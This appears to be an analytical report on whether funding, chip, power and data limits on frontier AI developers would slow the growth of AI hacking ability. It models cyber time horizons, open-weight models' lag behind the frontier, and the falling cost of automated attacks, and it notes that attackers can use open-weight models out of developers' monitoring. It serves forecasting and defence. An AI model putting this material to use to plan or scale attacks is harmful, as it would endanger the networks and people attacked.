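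The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would take in $68 billion over that period and could pay the rest of its costs from its savings, which were $132 billion at the end of September, before the share sale.

Money is more likely to run short in the later years. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, which is 1.5 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that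 the company's revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion.

Anthropic can cancel one large contract, its deal with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The deal is worth about $37 billion a year at full delivery, and cancelling it would cut the annual cost of the five deals to about $66 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's current revenue. Most of its other commitments are fixed. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reported in September that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments at the time either could not be cancelled or required payment whether or not it used the capacity.

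Fixed contracts make a gradual slowdown less likely. A developer that must pay for its computers anyway saves little by leaving them idle, so it will probably keep training until it is close to default. It would then have to renegotiate, sell itself or go bankrupt, and its training budget might fall very quickly.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The company has commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. It also cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted.

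On its February 2026 forecasts, OpenAI would run out of money during 2028 and need about $70 billion more to get through 2029. It expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in during 2026, $57 billion more in 2027, $85 billion more in 2028 and $51 billion more in 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). It had more than $130 billion at the end of September. Its revenue has grown faster than it expected in February, but it may well have raised its spending plans too.

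### What the market falls of autumn 2026 changed

AI shares fell for most of the autumn. On 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, investors worried that the new Congress would obstruct data centres. An index of chipmakers' shares fell by as much as 11.2% that day, and the hundred largest companies on the Nasdaq were on course to lose over $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By 25 November the chip index was 43% below its June record, and Anthropic's shares were 11% below the price at which the company had sold them the week before, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). In early December Anthropic's shares were 45% above that sale price.

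None of this reduced Anthropic's cash, because investors were selling the shares to one another. A lower valuation matters when a company wants to sell new shares. A company worth $1 trillion gives up about 2% of itself to raise $20 billion. If its value halves, raising the same amount takes about 4%, which is unpleasant for the owners but still affordable. If it needs $200 billion, the same fall in value means giving up 29% instead of 17%, and shareholders may refuse.

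The damage is greater among companies that build data centres with borrowed money. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18% in late November. At that rate, borrowing $1 billion for new chips would cost about $180 million a year in interest. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached record prices.

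Developers depend on these builders for computing capacity. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, quote a new warning in Anthropic's filing that some suppliers rely on outside finance, and that if it disappears or becomes more expensive, the capacity Anthropic has ordered could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A market fall could therefore shrink even a cash-rich developer's training budget a year or two later, because the computers it had planned to rent would not exist.

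Even the richest companies have begun to need to borrow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) projected in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects such companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Without loans, they would have to cut that investment by about a seventh, to about $1 trillion, which would still be far more than they invested in 2026.

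The companies had not visibly cut investment before the November falls. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole of 2026 had hardly changed since July. In late November, the server maker Dell raised its annual sales forecast for the third time that year, but its shares fell. Server orders were still rising, and they are a better guide to next year's training runs than share prices are.

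### Are chips, electricity or data running out?

The supply of AI computing power is still growing fast, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

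The largest training runs have grown faster than this supply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts their growth at fivefold a year, so their share of the world's new computing power doubles annually. If the largest run used 3% of that power today, the largest run in five years would use 96%. Long before then, the runs would have to grow only about as fast as the supply.

Developers have so far made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer that waited could start with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips at once. They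 have been doing that too, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A shortage of chips also raises prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices because its customers wanted more than it could supply. Memory chips are scarce too. In April 2026 Samsung expected the shortfall to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026).

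Electricity limits the construction of new data centres more than it limits any one training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 20 megawatts for its chips, and one ten times larger needs about 200. Epoch AI estimates that all AI draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York state, so the larger run would use at most about 2% of that power. A developer short of electricity could still train by using chips that now serve customers, but it would lose revenue.

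New sites are harder to get. The bank UBS estimates that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. If capacity was due to double that year, losing 30% of the addition would leave the country with 1.7 times its old capacity at the end of the year, about three months behind schedule. Shortfalls like this many years in a row would matter much more. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Connecting to the grid is another obstacle. In June the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

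The evidence on data is thinner. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. That would limit pretraining, which learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning can produce new material, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Hacking suits this method unusually well because, as Zhuo and colleagues note, an exploit in a cyber range either works or fails, so nobody has to label the answers. A shortage of text would therefore probably hold back hacking less than skills that are harder to check automatically.

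### Did the predicted plateau arrive?

Zhuo and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, writing in 2024, for the view that AI will level off. Roughly, the argument is that if each improvement costs several times as much as the one before, investors will eventually stop paying and progress will stop.

Suppose every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points to a model's score. A developer that paid $1 billion for a score of 60 would have to pay $10 billion for 70 and $100 billion for 80. If nobody will pay $1 trillion for 90, progress ends even though the relationship between spending and score still holds.

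Customers might pay very little for one model and a great deal for a slightly better one, because a moderate gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure on a long task into likely success.

AI capability had not plateaued by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, and GPT-6 Astra took over a network that a model released less than two months earlier had failed to take over. An average over two years could hide a slowdown in the last few months, but the cyber results from those months suggest that progress sped up.

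But they do not refute the argument about rising costs. Training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, so developers may have kept progress steady only by using far more compute each year. If so, each additional unit of compute already yields less improvement than the last, and progress would level off soon after funding or the supply of chips stopped growing, unless better methods compensated.

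Commercial returns have been more uneven. Anthropic took in 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.70 in the third. The drop in the third quarter may only reflect expensive capacity that it bought in a hurry. OpenAI's results are more worrying. Its sales stalled, in large part because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2, even though GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range for less than half of what its predecessor had cost. A model can become much better at hacking without becoming a product that companies will pay more for, which is what OpenAI's investors are funding.

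### What could replace the missing money?

A developer that lost its investors could fund training from its revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partner fees. That left $10.7 billion, more than the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. Anthropic could therefore have kept training at that scale without outside money, though it could not have increased its compute spending fourfold every year. OpenAI, which was planning for years of losses, would have had to cut back without investors.

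Better methods would let developers do more with the same compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 each year. If that continued, a $1 billion training run could achieve as much after two years as a $12 billion run at the start. But they assume that finding better methods requires a lot of compute for experiments. If so, a long slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. They also report that OpenAI projected that its own compute growth would slow from about 2028.

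A richer company could also buy a developer that ran out of money. Amazon and Google already invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). If two developers of equal size merged and put all their chips into one training run, the largest run could double in size without new chips. That equals about five months of growth at recent rates. The merged company could do this only once, and with fewer rivals it would have less reason to hurry.

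Governments might also step in, though in November 2025 the Trump administration seemed unwilling. After an OpenAI executive hinted at a federal guarantee for the company's data centres, a White House adviser rejected "AI bailouts" and Altman said that OpenAI did not want a guarantee, according to Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025). But nobody needed a rescue yet, and a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything might decide differently if OpenAI were about to fail and Chinese developers were not. Hacking ability would be one of the easier things to justify funding, because intelligence agencies use it themselves.

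### What the dot-com crash stopped

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 78%. Many internet start-ups closed, and telecommunications companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. The index did not regain its peak until 2015.

The technology kept improving throughout. Intel's Pentium 4 processor had 42 million transistors when it came out in November 2000, and the version released in February 2004 had 125 million. That is a doubling about every two years, the industry's usual pace. More people went online each year, and Google grew from a small start-up into a public company.

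Chipmakers could keep going when internet shares fell because they earned their money from people who bought computers, most of whom did not care about those shares. Frontier AI developers are more exposed because they rely on investors, who might pull out, to pay for the next generation of chips and data centres. The cable companies were similarly exposed, and they largely stopped building. Even so, the cables already in the ground carried more and more traffic because engineers kept improving the equipment at each end.

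A similar crash in AI would probably bankrupt some developers and delay the largest training runs for several years, while the survivors improved their methods on the computers they already had. They would have less time than the owners of the fibre cables did, because fibre lasts for decades. Computing hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper every year, so a data centre built in 2026 will be badly out of date by the early 2030s.

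## How much would cyber progress slow if compute growth slowed?

If developers' research compute grew half as fast, AI hacking ability would probably rise more slowly. Under one simple theory, it would rise exactly half as fast, so the cyber time horizon would double every 9.4 months instead of every 4.7 and grow about sixfold in two years instead of 34-fold. But the theory assumes that a shortage of researchers never holds progress back, which would mean that AI models that do research cannot make up for missing compute. That assumption looked doubtful by late 2026, when Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before even though its training compute was not growing any faster.

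### From compute to time horizon

In their 2025 paper on compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues start with this equation:

Y = F(A × C)

*Y* is the 50% time horizon in minutes, and *C* is the training compute in FLOP. *A* measures the quality of the training algorithms. If *A* rises from 1 to 3, a developer gets as much from one FLOP as it used to get from three. *A* × *C* is the effective compute, and *F* is the unknown rule that links it to the time horizon.

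Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *t* is time in years, *E* is the compute used for experiments and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality:

g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

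More experiments push this rate up, while past progress pulls it down. The two effects balance when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that compute has been growing so quickly that the balance returns within months of any disturbance.

The horizon's growth rate is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

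where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers always divide their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. Substituting gives the main result:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that the multiplier on g_R, the growth rate of research compute, was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

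They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If research compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would then grow about 3.4-fold a year. At half that growth rate, compute would take two years to grow fourfold, so it would double each year and the horizon would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

### Two years of slower cyber progress

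Nobody has measured γ for hacking. The table is based on the assumption that cyber progress also follows compute, and it starts from AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and an invented ten-hour horizon.

| Growth rate of research compute | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Ten-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.7 months | 34× | 340 hours |
| Halved | 9.4 months | 5.9× | 59 hours |
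| Quartered | 18.8 months | 2.4× | 24 hours |
| Zero | none | 1× | 10 hours |

If budgets stayed flat, developers would probably be near the third row, because the same money buys more compute each year as hardware gets cheaper. For compute to stop growing, spending would have to fall.

The last row understates progress in the first few years, because a developer whose compute had stopped growing would keep its chips and could run as many experiments each year as before. If algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year when compute stopped growing, and β is 1 (an assumed value), the second equation implies that *A* would take two years instead of one to grow 3.5-fold.

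Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on Whitfill and colleagues to attribute 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithms. If the same share applies to hacking, a ten-hour horizon would reach about 23 hours after two years of flat compute, then grow only about 1.4-fold over the next two years. Progress would fade over several years, so the slowdown would be easy to mistake for a temporary lull.

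### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute would grow at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–30 rate afterwards and that compute per dollar would keep rising at the historical rate.

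On that path, AI would reach 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 on software tasks that take a human a month. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones would be delayed more because developers would reach them mostly after compute growth had slowed. If hacking followed the same path, defenders would notice little difference before 2028.

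The projected dates are already outdated because they assume a seven-month doubling time. METR's later estimate for the period since 2023, which Tadepalli quotes, is 131 days, or a little over four months. The delays relative to the trend are more useful, though they also depend on how much OpenAI spends.

OpenAI has since raised its computing plans from the $350 billion in the 2025 report. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion, and by July the figure through 2030 was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that same month.

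If the first and last totals cover the same costs and years, OpenAI now plans to buy about 2.4 times as much compute as the projection assumed. If compute grows by 50% a year, that would bring a milestone forward by a little over two years, which could remove about half of the four-year delay.

Spending $856 billion on compute over five years would not prevent a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth. Its compute bill has been growing threefold a year. If that growth continued for five years and totaled $856 billion, the 2026 bill would be only $7 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. If the 2026 bill were, for illustration, $40 billion, spending would have to grow only about 1.8-fold a year to reach the same total.

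The projection can't simply be rerun with the new total, because Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives no separate figure for research or for each year. The article describes the total as covering all computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, including what OpenAI needs to serve customers. The plan also relies on revenue rising from $36 billion to $350 billion a year, which looked optimistic after OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn.

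### A test on two families of models

The theory predicts that if the algorithms stay the same, each doubling of training compute should lengthen the horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of very different sizes trained with much the same methods.

The Qwen models' horizons are estimates based on scores on ordinary benchmarks. The Llama models' horizons were measured directly on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The fit uses one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

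The line fits worst for the largest models, which had shorter horizons than it predicted. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text. A model with 405 billion parameters needs more text than one with 8 billion to make good use of its compute. After they corrected for this, the line explained 94.9% of the variation, but a curve that flattened for the largest models explained 97.2%.

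If that flattening is real, each further doubling of compute adds less capability. With slower compute growth, models would then reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. The largest models matter most for forecasting, so the disagreement between the line and the curve is more serious than it looks from the percentages.

The test also measures only how the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay fixed. It does not test the other half of the theory, that methods improve in proportion to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two model families decisive. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which have driven most of the recent progress in hacking.

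### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the equation for algorithmic progress. They assume that staff and compute can partly replace each other and that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI agents could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. By the appendix's figures, if research compute had been growing fivefold a year and that growth halved, effective research labour would have to grow more than eightfold a year to compensate.

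Adding researchers might not make up for slower compute growth. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, extra researchers can choose a better experiment or catch a bug before it starts, but they can't run it without the chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute. The estimates range from easy substitution to none, depending on how the paper models research.

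The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

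METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in the second judgment because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

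Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published estimate also depends on which models METR counts. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the years METR used for comparison, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

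Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, and those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the employees are even roughly right, most of the time they save does not turn into better models, since the company's progress only doubled. One reason could be that they have to wait for experiments to run.

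Measured gains among ordinary programmers were much smaller. METR (2026) reported in February that open-source developers had taken 19% longer with AI tools in early 2025. In a later experiment, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain may be larger, because the experiment probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. These results also predate the models Anthropic's researchers were using in October 2026.

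OpenAI's figures measure how much AI labour its researchers use, but not how much faster its models improve. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown substantially, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

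If AI assistance doubled the pace of research while compute growth halved, and the two effects simply multiplied, the cyber doubling time would stay at 4.7 months. It would be 7.2 months if AI raised the pace only 1.3-fold, and 3.1 months if AI tripled it. Across METR's range, AI labour could therefore offset anywhere from a modest part of a compute slowdown to more than all of it.

The effects might not simply multiply, because AI agents that do research also need chips. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. If the supply of chips stopped growing, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments, training or customers, unless each agent needed less compute.

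Tadepalli works out how much cheaper they would have to become for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. The condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the amount of AI labour the same chips can supply. Measured as a ratio, this is

r_E = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

where both rates are logarithmic and per year. The efficiency figure draws mainly on the falling inference prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured. At 1.07, each doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is just enough to sustain the next doubling. Models must also learn new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold everything up. Tadepalli's estimate for this second condition is 3.45, comfortably above the required 1.

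Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so how fast inference gets cheaper may affect future capability as well as the price of attacks.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, whereas Whitfill and colleagues treat it as the only limit on algorithmic progress. Who is right about a compute slowdown depends largely on which simplification is closer to the truth. In a July 2026 note for METR, however, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible reasons for an acceleration to end. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

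### Why did hacking speed up while chip sales slowed?

On Lyptus's measure, AI hacking ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. It sped up even though annual growth in AI chip sales fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, which lengthened the doubling time of sales from under five months to nine. If hacking ability had followed chip sales, its doubling time should have roughly doubled as well.

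The theory should be tested against frontier developers' research compute rather than chip sales, though, because research compute is the quantity in its equation. It can grow faster than chip sales while those developers buy a larger share of the chips. Compute for the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. But steady growth in compute should have produced steady progress, so the acceleration is still evidence against the assumption of a constant multiplier.

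A change in how developers used their compute probably explains the first part of the acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index rose 90% faster after April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon for software tasks sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also notes that the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Exploits are just as easy to check, so hacking could well have benefited in the same way.

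A developer can make this shift only once. If its training compute grows fourfold in a year and it raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once that share reaches half, raising it to 100% would only double the compute for reinforcement learning, which could then grow no faster than the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the software horizon, then growing tenfold a year, would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

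The cyber results showed no sign of a slowdown by December 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump that began with Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's later finding about Anthropic's training compute makes that less likely to explain the whole year. METR thought that causes other than AI contributed heavily to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Reinforcement learning may therefore have started the acceleration, with AI assistance driving it later.

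If the gains from reinforcement learning ran out and AI assistance did not replace them, a compute slowdown would slow cyber progress more than the simple calculation suggests. Losing the 40% to 90% acceleration that Epoch AI reports would lengthen the cyber doubling time from 4.7 months to between 6.6 and 8.9 months. Halving compute growth as well would lengthen it to between 13 and 18 months.

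## If frontier development stopped, would attackers keep gaining?

Attackers would probably keep gaining for at least a year or two after the best AI model stopped improving. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, and once they caught up, attackers could use the best hacking ability without a developer monitoring them. Attacks would also keep getting cheaper, though more slowly than now, because part of the fall in prices comes from frontier developers' work. Limits on access can delay attackers only until an open-weight model matches the best restricted one.

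Attackers could keep gaining even if nobody ever built a model better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra. Without any new frontier models, chips would still get cheaper and attackers would learn to get more out of the models they had. Open-weight developers could also catch up with Astra, and engineers could make models cheaper to run. Those two gains depend partly on new frontier models, because open-weight developers copy the leaders and the leaders often release cheaper versions of their own best models.

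### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers usually give both the same tasks, find the closed model that the open-weight one matches, and count the months between the two releases. AISI's July 2026 comparison used its cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines several benchmarks into one score.

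The Decoder reports that Lyptus also estimated the lag, putting it at 5.7 months. That figure is for an earlier model, GLM-5, according to agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The most recent estimate is 6-7 months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag |
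|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Lyptus | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The six estimates agree fairly well, but three are for the same model. Epoch AI uses different tests, so the higher figure for GLM-5.3 does not show that the gap is widening. All six estimates leave out models that the frontier companies have built but not released, so the companies' real lead is longer.

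A model can be close behind the best models on one kind of attack and far behind on another. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step test attack called The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it three months earlier.

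K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker who can retry freely against weak networks therefore faces a shorter lag than one who needs a reliable exploit for a modern browser. The testers did not estimate K3's lag in months, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in.

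In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh cited a lag of four to six months between frontier and open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so that lag would put an open-weight equivalent between January and March 2027. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expected open-weight models to have comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. His forecast therefore allows for a much longer delay, up to the end of that year. This is reasonable because AISI measured the lag on easier tests than Zero Energy and has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

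### Catching up with a frontier that stands still

Attackers who rely on open-weight models stay behind the frontier while it keeps moving. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a six-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight one can. If frontier development stopped, open-weight models would catch up.

How quickly rivals caught up would depend partly on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Rivals could keep training on GPT-6.2 Astra's answers until their own models matched it, but if OpenAI stopped selling it, they would have to make the remaining improvements themselves.

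Distillation may not transfer hacking skill well. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying its models would get few answers to those requests.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. CAISI found that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. Developers can also teach hacking without copying anyone, by training a model on a cyber range, where they can check whether each exploit worked. Blocking dangerous answers may slow the followers but probably won't stop them.

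Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, provide the figures for a rough estimate of how long catching up would take without copying. They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and that better algorithms make the same computing 2.8 times as effective. A developer with a constant budget would then gain a factor of about 3.9 a year. If the leader stood still with *r* times as much effective compute, the follower would catch up after

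t = ln(*r*) / ln(3.9)

years. By ChinaTalk's count, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which makes *t* about two years. If the follower had to halve its budget, it would need only another six months.

The two models might be similar well before then. In the paper's formula, a model trained with *C* operations has a loss (its average error in predicting text) of

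L = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the part of the follower's loss above 1.7 is 54% higher than the leader's. The gap falls to 24% after a year and to less than 1% after two years.

But loss is a poor guide to hacking ability, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, as the best hacking models now are. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even after frontier developers, who do much of the research, had stopped. So two years may be too short an estimate without copying.

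### What would a $168 attack cost two years later?

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. The table shows what the same work would cost after a halt, depending on what continued to improve.

| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the faster recent rate | 10× | $17 | $1.70 |
| Everything, at the slower recent rate | 5× | $34 | $6.70 |
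| Algorithms and hardware | 4.3× | $39 | $9 |
| Algorithms only | 3× | $56 | $19 |
| Hardware only | 1.4× | $118 | $82 |

The top two rows probably overstate how much attackers would gain, because their rates come from years when frontier developers were competing and releasing new models. A new model can cut the price of existing abilities very quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a model that appeared in the same month as GPT-6 Astra. That model would not exist if OpenAI had closed its research department on the day it launched Astra.

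A rule against building stronger models would still have allowed GPT-6.1 Sol, since it only made roughly the same performance cheaper. The price after a halt would depend on what the rule banned. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs, so it would bring the price closer to the bottom row. Engineers could still improve the software that runs existing models, so the price would probably fall somewhat faster than it would from better hardware alone.

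OpenAI also sets the price of its own model and might not pass on lower costs. The lower figures become much more likely once an open-weight model matches Astra and hosting companies compete to run it.

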